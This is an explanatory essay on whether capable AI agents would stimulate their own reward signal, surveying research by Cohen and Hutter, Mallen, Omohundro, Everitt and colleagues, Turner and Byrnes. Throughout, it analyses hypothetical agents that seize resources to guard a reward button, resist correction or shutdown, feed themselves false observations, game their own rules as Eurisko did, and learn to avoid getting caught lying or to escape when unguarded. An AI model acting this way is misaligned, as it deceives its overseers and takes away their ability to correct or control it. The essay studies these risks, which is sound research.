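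Whether guarding would absorb unlimited resources also depends on the dangers of guarding. Seizing power stations provokes people who might otherwise have left the agent alone, and large new structures can fail in unexpected ways. Cohen acknowledges that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward forever has good reason not to take its own computer apart, in case something goes wrong. A cautious agent might decide against building a planet-sized fortress for the same reason. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore depends on their assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for resources, because taking the energy is safer than leaving it only if the agent would win.

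### What exactly does the agent overwrite?

In a more careful version of the harmless-addict argument, the agent tampers with more than its individual rewards. The return G is a sum of many rewards, and it falls if someone switches the agent off halfway through. But G is also a number in a computer, and if the agent can replace each reward with the maximum, perhaps it can replace the whole sum. A fixed sum doesn't depend on whether the power stays on, so the agent would have no reason to prevent a shutdown. It might also overwrite its estimate of its chances of survival, so that it always expected to survive.

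Whether an agent would do this depends on how it evaluates the plan beforehand. The robot with γ = 0.999 chooses between plans by predicting the rewards that would follow each one and adding them up with the usual discount. Securing the button comes to about 5,750 points. If the robot instead overwrote the place where it stores the sum, every plan would then look equally good to it, so it would have no reason to go on pressing the button, and the rewards would stop. By its present method of prediction, this plan is worth about zero. Setting its estimate of survival to 100% would do no better, because by its present estimate the real chance of survival would stay the same.

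Cohen makes a similar point about a smaller change. The interviewers suggested that an agent would alter a line of its own code before trying to take over the world, because altering the code would be much easier. Cohen answered that if an agent believes its reward depends on a certain memory cell, it can set that cell to the maximum, but it can also predict that people will shut it down the next day. Overwriting the cell is a good plan only if the agent also stops people from restoring the cell or turning off the computer.

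An agent with a different design could become idle. If it measures success by the number in the register that holds the total, and counts that number as soon as it appears, its best policy is to overwrite the register, and it then has nothing left to do. A reinforcement learner could also become idle by accident, if it changed a program without realising that the program was its own planner. In both cases the agent would probably be harmless once idle, but it might do damage before then, for instance to get access to the register.

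Whether a wireheading agent would protect its future depends on how it wireheads. An agent that takes over a channel through which rewards keep arriving has a reason to protect those future rewards. It would lose that reason if it destroyed its own means of comparing futures, but an agent that plans well by its present standard would usually avoid doing so. If an AI reliably made itself useless, its developers would probably try to fix the fault and build another.

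### Does a limit on reward help?

Cohen and Hutter's magic box shows a number between 0 and 1, so the reward for each step is bounded. The guarding argument still applies, because the agent can always try to receive the maximum for longer or with more certainty. If reward had no upper limit, the agent would have another reason to gather resources. The *AIXIjs* simulation has a largest reward only because its programming language can't safely represent larger whole numbers. An agent that could redesign how it stores numbers might seek more and more memory to store larger rewards. With unbounded rewards, several plans could also have infinite returns, and the formula couldn't rank them.

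A limit on the total reward has a very different effect. Metoyer gives an agent three needs, each starting at 0.5, and defines its "drive" as the sum of their squares, which is 0.75 at the start. The needs grow over time. At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in its drive, or a negative reward if the drive rises. Over an episode these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed 0.75. This limit holds for every discount factor, even γ = 1.

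The agent in Metoyer's set-up can tamper by pressing a control that resets all its needs to zero. It also gets a separate reward of up to 1 for finishing a task, such as finding a key and opening a door. Since endless pressing can earn at most 0.75, the best policy is to press once or twice and still finish the task. In a calculation on a small grid, the option to tamper added only 0.012 to 0.048 points to the best possible return. An agent that follows this policy would also gain nothing from a fortress, since it would get no more reward inside one.

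This protection lasts only as long as the agent can't change the rule that produces the limit. Metoyer's agent can reset its needs, but it can't alter the formula that turns needs into reward or forge the reward for the task. A more capable agent that could do either would be in the same position as the agent with a button that gives it 10 points per step.

### When the horizon ends with the episode

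The robot in the worked examples plans for an unlimited future, giving later rewards gradually less weight. Training usually works in episodes, each a stretch of actions that share one reward, and an agent that learned to want reward might care only about the current episode. Alex Mallen develops this point in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Mallen uses "fitness-seekers" for possible AIs that pursue reward, or something closely connected with it, because training favours whatever succeeds by that measure. The classic fitness-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. Others might want each action to receive as much reinforcement as possible, or want developers to choose them for deployment.

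The end of an episode differs from a discount factor because rewards after it count for nothing. In the first worked example, suppose there is no discounting but the episode has N steps left. Work is then worth N points and the button 10(N − 20), so the robot goes to the button only if it has at least 23 steps left. Once there, it does better to press the button immediately if it has fewer than about 190 steps left, and to secure the button first if it has more. Even a brilliant planner would leave the button unsecured in a 100-step episode, because the episode is too short for protection to increase its total reward.

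Mallen applies the same reasoning to taking power from people, which would require many actions. An AI that receives its reward after building a single training environment for another AI is unlikely to have taken irreversible control by then. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, a takeover could plausibly be the best way to get a high reward. The risk therefore depends on how long the AI believes its episode to be when it has access to dangerous tools.

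That can be hard to tell from outside, because an episode may not match one conversation or one task. When developers train an AI to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the work and the check are different episodes. Many conversations could also form a single episode if they contribute to one shared reward. AIs in separate short episodes might also cooperate, which Mallen considers a serious concern.

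A short episode should also make self-stimulation easier to notice. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside a sealed environment, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if it knows that developers will remove this tendency afterwards, just as the robot with γ = 0.9 presses at once. An AI that wants to keep its influence over later behaviour would decline. Mallen acknowledges that the AI may not believe the offer, which weakens the test. All of this reasoning concerns idealised cases, and Mallen expects real AIs to have mixed motives.

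Designers can try to shorten the horizon further. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) discusses a training method that addresses reward hacking over several steps. It trains the AI to choose each action for its immediate result, which includes a human's opinion of whether the action is a good idea in general, so the foresight comes from the human. In the worked example, the points the robot earns at the button would give it no credit for the 20 steps it took to get there, so it would take those steps only if its overseer approved of them. Mallen thinks this kind of training could favour an AI that chooses each action only for that action's own return, and that such an AI could hardly take over with a single action. But the separate actions could easily be made to cooperate, because an action that had gained control of the reward system could reward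 all the others with very little effort.

A short planning horizon may not stay short. Mallen suspects that an AI that reflects on its goals during deployment may drift towards longer-term ones. Even a small long-term goal gives the AI a reason to shape what it will want later, while a desire for immediate reward gives it little reason to preserve that desire. The goal of getting "reward on this episode" may also stop making sense to an AI once it controls the whole reward process.

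If the horizon stays short, developers may be able to create something like the harmless addict on purpose. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, also from 2026, Mallen proposes that developers give a reward-seeking AI most of what it wants. In his example, an AI wants developers to run a training update with a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether they ever use the updated model. The developers could do this after every task, unless they caught the AI undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Since they would already be offering almost the full reward, the AI would gain from a takeover only if it thought the takeover was more likely to succeed than the developers were to keep their promise.

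This depends on the reward having a maximum that developers can provide. It also depends on the AI's chances in a conflict. Mallen doesn't expect the arrangement to hold once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could then be nearly certain of winning. If an AI also has a second, more ambitious goal, satisfying the modest one might even make it more dangerous, because it could then concentrate on the other. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that other people or AIs trying to take power could easily win these AIs over with rewards of their own, because it often takes so little to satisfy them.

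## Would an agent with goals about the world refuse?

The agents in the previous two sections mostly wanted reward. An agent might instead want something outside itself, such as victories at chess, and use an internal signal only to keep track of them. The best argument that capable agents would refuse to stimulate themselves concerns agents like this. It has three premises:

- The agent has a world-directed goal.
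- It foresees that self-stimulation would end its pursuit of that goal.
- It judges every plan, including any plan to change itself, by the goal it has now.

If all three hold, the agent will turn down self-stimulation even when it would be easy and perfectly safe.

### A chess machine with a counter

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro imagines a chess machine that wants to win as many games as possible over its future. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise the count without playing.

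Suppose the machine expects to win 100 games if it plays. If it instead edits the counter to read 1,000,000, it will spend its time on the counter from then on and never win another game.

| Plan | Predicted wins | Predicted counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 100 | 100 |
| Edit the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A machine that scores plans by predicted wins will play chess, while one that scores them by the predicted counter reading will edit the counter, even though both agree on every fact in the table. Omohundro's machine scores plans by predicted wins. It predicts that a version of itself that edits the counter would do worse at chess, so it works to prevent that change.

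The refusal depends on the second premise. If the machine could edit the counter and then play as well as before, it would expect 100 wins either way and would have no reason to refuse.

A better understanding of the world helps the machine that wants wins avoid editing the counter by mistake. In its experience, high readings have always accompanied wins, so with a crude model it might suspect that raising the counter causes wins. If it gives this idea a probability q, it expects 1,000,000q wins from editing, which is more than 100 whenever q is above 0.01%. A machine that understands that the counter only records wins will set q far below 0.01%.

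The same knowledge has the opposite effect on a machine whose goal is a high reading. It will make an edit as soon as it estimates the chance of success at more than 0.01%, and learning how its memory works can raise that estimate. Greater capability therefore protects against self-stimulation only if the goal is already about the world. This fits Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

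### Judging a change before or after it happens

The third premise is easiest to see in a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Yampolskiy also quotes. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He has to decide while he still opposes killing, so he will refuse if he correctly predicts what the pill does. Yudkowsky takes this to support a "folk theorem" that rational agents will ordinarily change themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences. *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so the change is a bad plan by its present standard.

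Tomasik suggests that whether an agent stimulates itself or refuses depends on when it evaluates an action. He imagines an agent that could rewrite its code to report the maximum reward whatever happens. If it evaluates the rewrite afterwards, with the new code, it gives the rewrite the highest possible score, but if it evaluates the rewrite beforehand, with its current code, it sees that it would stop improving the world and gives a very low score. Tomasik says he has not thought about the problem a lot and has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves.

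Yampolskiy describes an early case involving Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko looked for interesting discoveries and could change its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found it inactive in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. Lenat solved this by keeping the code for the reward function separate from the code that Eurisko could modify. The case shows that a program can have a worthwhile goal and still lose it, but it is not a counterexample to the argument, because Eurisko had no fixed standard by which to judge changes to its standards and probably could not foresee the result.

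### What the theorems prove

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) state the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. A utility function here is a rule that scores each possible history between 0 and 1. They compare three kinds of agent.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. If h is the history up to a given step, it maximises the expected value of

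u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + ...

A realistic agent scores every future step by its present utility function:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + ...

The realistic agent takes into account that changing its utility function would change its later actions. An ignorant agent uses the same sum, but predicts its later actions as if its utility function could not change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. It can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that good play earns 0.6 per step by the original function. After the replacement, the agent would be satisfied with any outcome, so it would play carelessly and earn only 0.05 per step by the original function.

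| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Replacing the goal is optimal |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | The agent is indifferent |
| Realistic | 60 | about 6 | The agent makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent reaches the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), by replacing its goal. After that, it may try only to survive, which could make it hard to stop, or it may be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent has no incentive to replace its goal, but it might do so by accident, or damage its own circuits, because it assigns these changes the same value as leaving itself intact.

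The theorem for the realistic agent is that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. That result is weaker because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which may or may not modify itself.

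The theorem for realistic agents applies to perfect planners that know exactly which actions would modify them and how. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well, because the realistic value function is the agent's expected performance as measured by its original goal. The more useful result is that foresight alone does not lead to refusal. A version of the hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its later actions will change still replaces its goal.

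The proof also assumes that neither the agent's observations nor its utility depends on the modifications it has made. This excludes some real motives for changing a goal. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored utility function, or might need the storage space used by part of the function. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its opponents, so that they believe its threats. Häggström (2020) introduces a paper, written with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, about similar game-theoretic reasons for an AI to modify its utility function.

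A realistic agent will protect whatever goal it starts with, even a bad one. It will resist correction if its designers made a mistake in the utility function, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns if they intended it to learn its goal gradually. In the chess example, the original utility is just the reward the agent receives, so a realistic agent would keep pursuing reward. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to give high rewards without wins, which would let it stimulate its own reward signal while keeping its goal.

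### Planning with the current reward function

Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, they recommend that an agent plan with its current reward function, a proposal they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite all their own code. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for a state of the world S when the reward function has settings Θ. An ordinary agent maximises the sum

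R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + ...

so it gains if it can change the later settings to more generous ones. An agent that plans with its current reward function uses Θ₁ throughout. Changing tomorrow's settings does nothing to the score that it gives tomorrow's events today.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push two rocks and a diamond into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock in the goal area earns +1 or −1 per step, and another does so for the diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. The settings change to the correct values if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also flip them by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent makes both settings positive and pushes all three objects into the goal area. It then earns 3 per step, compared with at most 1 under the correct settings.

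An agent that plans with its current reward function leaves the tiles alone, but its behaviour towards the user depends on its foresight. If it foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects the diamond, as the designers want.

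Even when this method works, it protects the reward function but not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The car's reward function is unchanged but receives a false position. In another of their grids, the agent sees only nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

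### Basing the goal on a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) offers a way to deal with false inputs. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and computes its utility from that model rather than directly from its observations. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief. A false picture of happy dogs would not serve this concern, because it would make him less able to tell how they really were.

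Hibbard tests the idea in a simple environment with three on–off variables. The variables cycle through seven combinations, with a 1% chance of deviating at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores 1 whenever one of its actions matches the hidden third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a delusion box.

Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the correct model will not use the box, because it needs accurate observations to succeed. False observations cannot make its action match the hidden variable, and overwriting its observations would prevent it from noticing deviations from the cycle. It would gradually lose track of the cycle until it did no better than random guessing, which scores 0.5 on average.

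Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples and not a proof for a broad class of agents. In practice, designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned the model to which the description will apply. If they specify a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, for example, the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and it might find nothing, or the wrong thing.

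Further training can also change how the model represents the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still used the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. If the reward function wrongly counts certain beliefs as success, the agent may be able to earn reward by making itself hold them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the problem of false inputs only if the reward function can accurately determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

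### Why would the agent care about the real goal?

Critics of Omohundro's argument ask why an agent rewarded for a proxy, such as a counter, would prefer the "real" goal behind it. The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* presents their view that this expectation is "pure anthropic projection". A chess machine may know that it is cheating and not mind.

The critics are right about an agent that wants the counter to be high, as Omohundro grants. Such a machine could understand exactly what its designers meant by winning without having that as its goal. Omohundro's argument starts with an agent that already wants to win and does not explain how it came to want this. As the example of the box and the camera showed, reward alone cannot convey such a goal unambiguously, so whether an agent would have it depends largely on what training tends to produce. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's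 thesis, finds strong evidence that AIs could have the drives he describes, but argues that further assumptions are needed to show that AIs in general would have them.

Training might also produce a goal about the world that the designers didn't intend. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* expects an AI to want something loosely correlated with its reward, and perhaps to fill the universe with chessboards piled high with tiny pieces. This AI would refuse to edit its counter just as firmly as one that wanted to win at chess.

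An agent needs only some goal beyond its own counter to refuse self-stimulation, and that goal can be harmful. This also helps to answer the critics' other objection. They argue that if the machine understands winning well enough to reject every clever way of cheating, its designers could just tell it to win without endangering anyone and to ask if it is unsure. Alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, would then be easy. But an agent can understand an instruction without wanting to follow it. The essay also includes a reply on Omohundro's behalf, that designers will have many chances to get a safeguard wrong and a single failure could be catastrophic.

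The objection still has some force, because "winning" may be as hard to specify as safety. Another reader suggests that an AI could leave its reward and senses alone and still satisfy its goal in the easiest way available. An AI that wants paperclips to exist might decide that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many, and stop working. It would be about as useless as one that stimulated its own reward signal, even though its goal is about the world and its signal is intact. Greater capability would probably make these loopholes easier to find.

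### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, challenges the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If the chess machine gives up the goal of winning, it will win fewer games. But winning is then no longer its goal, so it is not failing to do anything its current goals require. The paper concludes that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational in its choice of means.

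This objection weakens the claim that every rational agent would refuse, but Omohundro's argument doesn't need that claim. A machine that always chooses the plan with the most predicted wins won't choose to give up the goal of winning, whether or not giving it up would be irrational. The third premise can therefore describe how a particular agent makes decisions. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan finds it plausible that AIs will have such self-preserving preferences, and says that the paper has a narrow target.

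In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to argue that even an agent with randomly selected desires would have some bias towards preserving them. This suggests that goal preservation may be common, but a bias is much weaker than the guarantee that Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove for realistic agents.

### Can the agent predict what a change will do?

Yampolskiy mainly doubts the agent's foresight. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a real agent is more like someone who finds an unlabelled pill and has to analyse it to learn its effects. Yampolskiy supposes that an agent can predict with 99% accuracy what modifying its reward function would do, which would already be superhuman. One decision in a hundred would still be wrong, and a machine that made trillions of decisions a second would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on.

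If each change carried an independent 1% risk of corrupting the goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 changes and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. For the goal to have a 99% chance of surviving a million changes, the agent would have to reduce the risk to about one in 100 million per change.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a careful agent. Very few of its trillions of decisions would be about changing itself, and many mistakes would leave the goal intact. It could also try a change on a copy first, or refuse any change it didn't understand. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before they modify anything. But an agent that refuses every change it is unsure about may be unable to improve. *Preference stability* also notes that less advanced agents may not know of any improvement that would preserve their goals.

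Greater capability should help with this problem if the agent's ability to predict itself grows faster than its complexity. But a mistake could be hard to undo. If a faulty change left the chess machine with the goal of a high reading, the machine would have a reason to resist repair.

Yampolskiy also suggests a loophole. An agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and give itself an easier one. The hedonistic agent would have this meta-goal, because it scores the future by whatever goal it will have then. A realistic agent could know that its designers had built it to fulfil goals and still reject an easier one, because it would judge the change by its present goal. The loophole therefore exists only if the agent's method of choosing plans rewards it for fulfilling whatever goal it has at the time.

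### When one component outgrows the rest

So far the agent has been a single decision-maker, but *Superintelligence and wireheading* divides it into parts. In that post, Stuart Armstrong argues that even an agent with a world-directed goal could stimulate itself if the part that makes decisions became more capable than the others. This part might choose actions that distort future ratings from the valuing part, which rates its plans. It might also rewire the valuing part to give high ratings, and would then have a reason to protect the altered part.

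Armstrong also describes a less deliberate failure. Suppose the part of the AI that predicts outcomes represents humans only roughly. With far more computing power, it might start to classify things everywhere as human and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. The AI would then probably be useless but harmless. But if the part that values outcomes broke down in a similar way, a competent AI could end up pursuing more or less random values.

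A commenter on the post asks why anyone would train the decision-making part to raise the ratings of future decisions, rather than to make the present decision well. The commenter also doubts Armstrong's suggestion that the other parts would seek more resources, since the valuing part would have to approve any plan to get them. These replies make Armstrong's scenario less likely, but they depend on how designers train the parts. If designers trained the decision-making part on the sum of its ratings over time, they might create a reward maximiser inside an agent whose stated goal was about the world.

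Something similar happened in Eurisko, though no part of the program was very intelligent. Eurisko gave credit to rules that had contributed to good results. One rule got a very high rating just by searching for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of their proposers. In a passage that *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes, Omohundro expects advanced AIs to need internal "police forces" or "immune systems" against parts that counterfeit success, and adds that these defenses must not become corrupted themselves.

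## Does reinforcement learning produce agents that want reward?

Whether a capable AI would stimulate its own reward signal depends largely on what its training has led it to want. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, because reward acts on the agent from outside, by changing the network that chooses its actions. Most critics accept this description of training but disagree with Turner about what kind of agent it produces.

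### How reward changes a network

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. After the agent has acted and received a reward, the training algorithm changes the weights. In its simplest form, the change is

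θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that keeps the steps short. Reward therefore sets the size of the step. A large reward raises the action's probability more than a small one, a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

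Suppose the cleaning robot sees a cup and is equally likely to pick it up or drive past, and a single weight controls this choice. It picks up the cup. With α = 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of picking up the next cup from 50% to about 51%, and a reward of 10 raises it to about 62%. The robot doesn't need to think about reward for this to happen. Only the training algorithm uses R, which isn't among the network's inputs.

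An update can reinforce only what the robot did, so training strengthens tapping the sensor only once the robot has tapped it. Turner accepts that an accidental tap could start this process, and advises designers to keep the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

### Turner's argument

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Most of those thoughts were about the world, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care more about reward itself, which Turner calls a path to wireheading. But reward doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests pleasure.

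Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favour agents that want reward over agents that want something else that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't mainly aim to do that. This example shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that pursues it, but it doesn't show how often it does.

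Other people appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the optimal policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is. If one situation brings a huge reward, the algorithm raises the value of the situations that lead to it, then the value of the situations that lead to those, and so on. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough rounds, the high values would spread back to the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get the drug. But these theorems assume that the learner has information about every action in every situation. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so designers won't build agents that explore like this.

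Turner then considers an agent that understands its own training. Training updates have strengthened its thoughts about putting litter in the bin, and it now learns that pressing a certain button triggers these updates. It can predict that if it pressed the button, it would become more inclined to press it again and end up collecting less litter. It therefore declines to press the button, by the argument from goal preservation.

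Such an agent might still seize the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse. He considers this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

The argument requires the agent to care about litter before it meets the button. Turner expected learning to happen in this order, so he predicted that intelligent agents would have some desire for reward, but a secondary and fairly weak one. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free method adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model for predicting the results of its actions. A model-based agent has such a model and uses it to plan.

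### Agents that plan

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that a model-free method can produce an agent that plans. In Gwern's example, a network repeatedly chooses between a left lever, which gives a reward of 1, and a right lever, which gives none. A simple network without memory learns to choose left. If someone swaps the levers after training, it keeps choosing left and gets no reward. Turner's account fits this network well, since the network has only learned a habit.

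Now suppose the network has a memory and can see its past rewards, and the levers sometimes swap during training. When they swap after training, this network picks the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other one, even though its weights are fixed. The training algorithm contains no model of the levers, but the network it produced behaves as if it had one and used it to find reward.

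This shows that policy-gradient training can produce an agent that tracks reward, at least when the agent can see its rewards and fixed habits keep failing. But Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The lever game can't test for this because it has no task apart from the reward.

Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves and evaluating the resulting positions with a neural network. Turner doesn't think it optimises reward, because most of its strength comes from the network's learned evaluations. Gwern sees the network as only a store of shortcuts, and argues that with enough search the program corrects any mistakes in it. He notes that such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make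 a win safer, because the reward depends on winning, not on the margin. This is good evidence that search can override a learned proxy such as capturing pieces. But AlphaZero searches only over positions on the board, so, like Cohen's agent whose only experience is chess, it can maximise reward without considering self-stimulation.

Seth Herd, who has worked on the neuroscience of decision-making, thinks Turner's claim has little bearing on the systems that should worry people. He argues that an agent will maximise reward if it chooses the actions with the highest estimated future reward and its estimates are fairly accurate. He thinks people do this too, but badly. Someone who is offered Nozick's experience machine imagines the distress of the family they would leave behind, and this vivid thought outweighs many pleasures that they imagine less clearly. Herd therefore expects better reasoners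 to pursue reward more consistently. Another participant in the discussion objects that very rational people still give up reward for the things they care about most.

Herd's two conditions nearly define a reward maximiser. Much then depends on how the agent makes estimates in situations it has never experienced, such as its first chance to press the button.

### What a planner learns to value

Before Turner's essay appeared, Steve Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the human brain, had examined these estimates in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His model-based agent can't look up the reward for a plan it is only imagining, so it scores the plan with a value function, an estimate learned from past rewards.

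Byrnes compares the whole system to an agent with desires and "a little demon" that edits them. If the agent expected 10 points from something and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon reduces the agent's desire for whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon doesn't understand the world and works by rules of thumb. The whole system is built to maximise reward, but the part that makes plans follows its present desires, which may be for a clean floor, for praise or for the reward signal itself.

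Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, all else equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. He thinks a weak drive is more likely. One reason is that if the credit-assignment process gives most of the credit to what came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much of it.

His other reason, which he calls "finders keepers", is that the demon acts only when a reward is surprising. Suppose the cleaning robot values an event by adding two numbers, one for litter falling into the bin and one for the counter going up. It learned to value litter at 1 before it knew about the counter, so the number for the counter starts at 0. When it bins an item, it expects a reward of 1 and gets 1, so the demon leaves both numbers unchanged. The robot can therefore know that the counter produces its reward without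 wanting the counter to go up.

This protection ends if the robot taps the sensor, because the robot expects 0 and gets 1. If the demon changes each number involved by half the error, the value of the counter rises to 0.5. When the robot next bins an item, it expects 1.5 and gets 1, so both numbers fall by 0.25, to 0.75 for litter and 0.25 for the counter. If the robot keeps alternating between tapping and binning, the value of litter falls by a quarter each round. After ten rounds litter is worth about 0.06 and the counter about 0.94, so the robot now wants the counter to go up and hardly cares about litter.

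### Staying away from the button

A robot with enough foresight could predict this and decide never to tap. Byrnes compares it to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". This partly supports the popular claim about capable agents, because foresight would keep the robot away from self-stimulation. But the robot must already value litter, and it must understand the danger before its first few taps. Byrnes points out that much learning happens early, before an agent is very intelligent. He also worries that an agent could use the same foresight to lock in its values before its designers had finished correcting them.

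One critic replied that this can work only if reward and task agree almost perfectly everywhere else. When people rate an AI's answers, the AI can nearly always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate most highly. Small differences between a good answer and a highly rated one occur throughout training, so there is no single button to avoid. Byrnes answered that training won't necessarily produce the policy that gets slightly more reward, since other features of the training algorithm may favour a different one.

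An agent that foresees how training will change it may avoid reward or pursue it, depending on how training works. Byrnes and another participant discussed an agent that likes raspberries but could earn more reward by collecting blueberries. If each reward changes the agent's desires as it goes along, the agent should avoid blueberries so that it doesn't come to like them. If training instead compares whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, the agent should collect blueberries. Doing so makes training more likely to keep its policy, including its liking for raspberries, so the agent has a reason to pursue reward even if it doesn't value reward for its own sake.

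### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes is more pessimistic in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. Almost all rewards used today are behaviorist. He contrasts them with the rewards behind human social behaviour, which he thinks depend partly on what a person is thinking.

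With a behaviourist reward, a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying. Supervisors will miss some lies, so "don't get caught" predicts the reward better than "don't lie", and Byrnes expects training to push the AI towards avoiding detection. He doubts that the extra complexity of this rule will prevent that, since existing programs can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

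Developers could set traps by giving the AI an apparent chance to misbehave and penalising it if it does. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the prison unguarded with the front door open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him prefer prison.

An AI trained like this doesn't necessarily want reward for its own sake. Byrnes's argument also covers an AI that wants to write an excellent scientific paper, since a secret copy of itself outside the laboratory could buy computers and run experiments for it. But he thinks one design does lead an AI directly to the reward process, which is to let it see someone press a button just before each reward. Because the press is obvious and always predicts the reward, the AI will come to value button presses, and may try to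 take the button or force the person to press it. If a program calculated the reward out of the AI's sight, for example from camera footage, the AI would have no such obvious thing to want.

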